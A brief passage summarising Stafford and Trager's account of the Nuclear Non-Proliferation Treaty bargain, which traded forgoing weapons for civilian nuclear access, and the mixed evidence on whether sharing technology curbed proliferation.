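By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to giving up a right that others kept, and several could have built a bomb within a decade. The final text of 1968 required them to forgo nuclear weapons and promised them access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the middle range, where countries were close enough to be a threat but not so close that they refused to stop.

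About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, but many countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, so we can't tell how much sharing nuclear technology helped. Sharing it may even have done some harm. Stafford and Trager cite studies which found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that countries that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.
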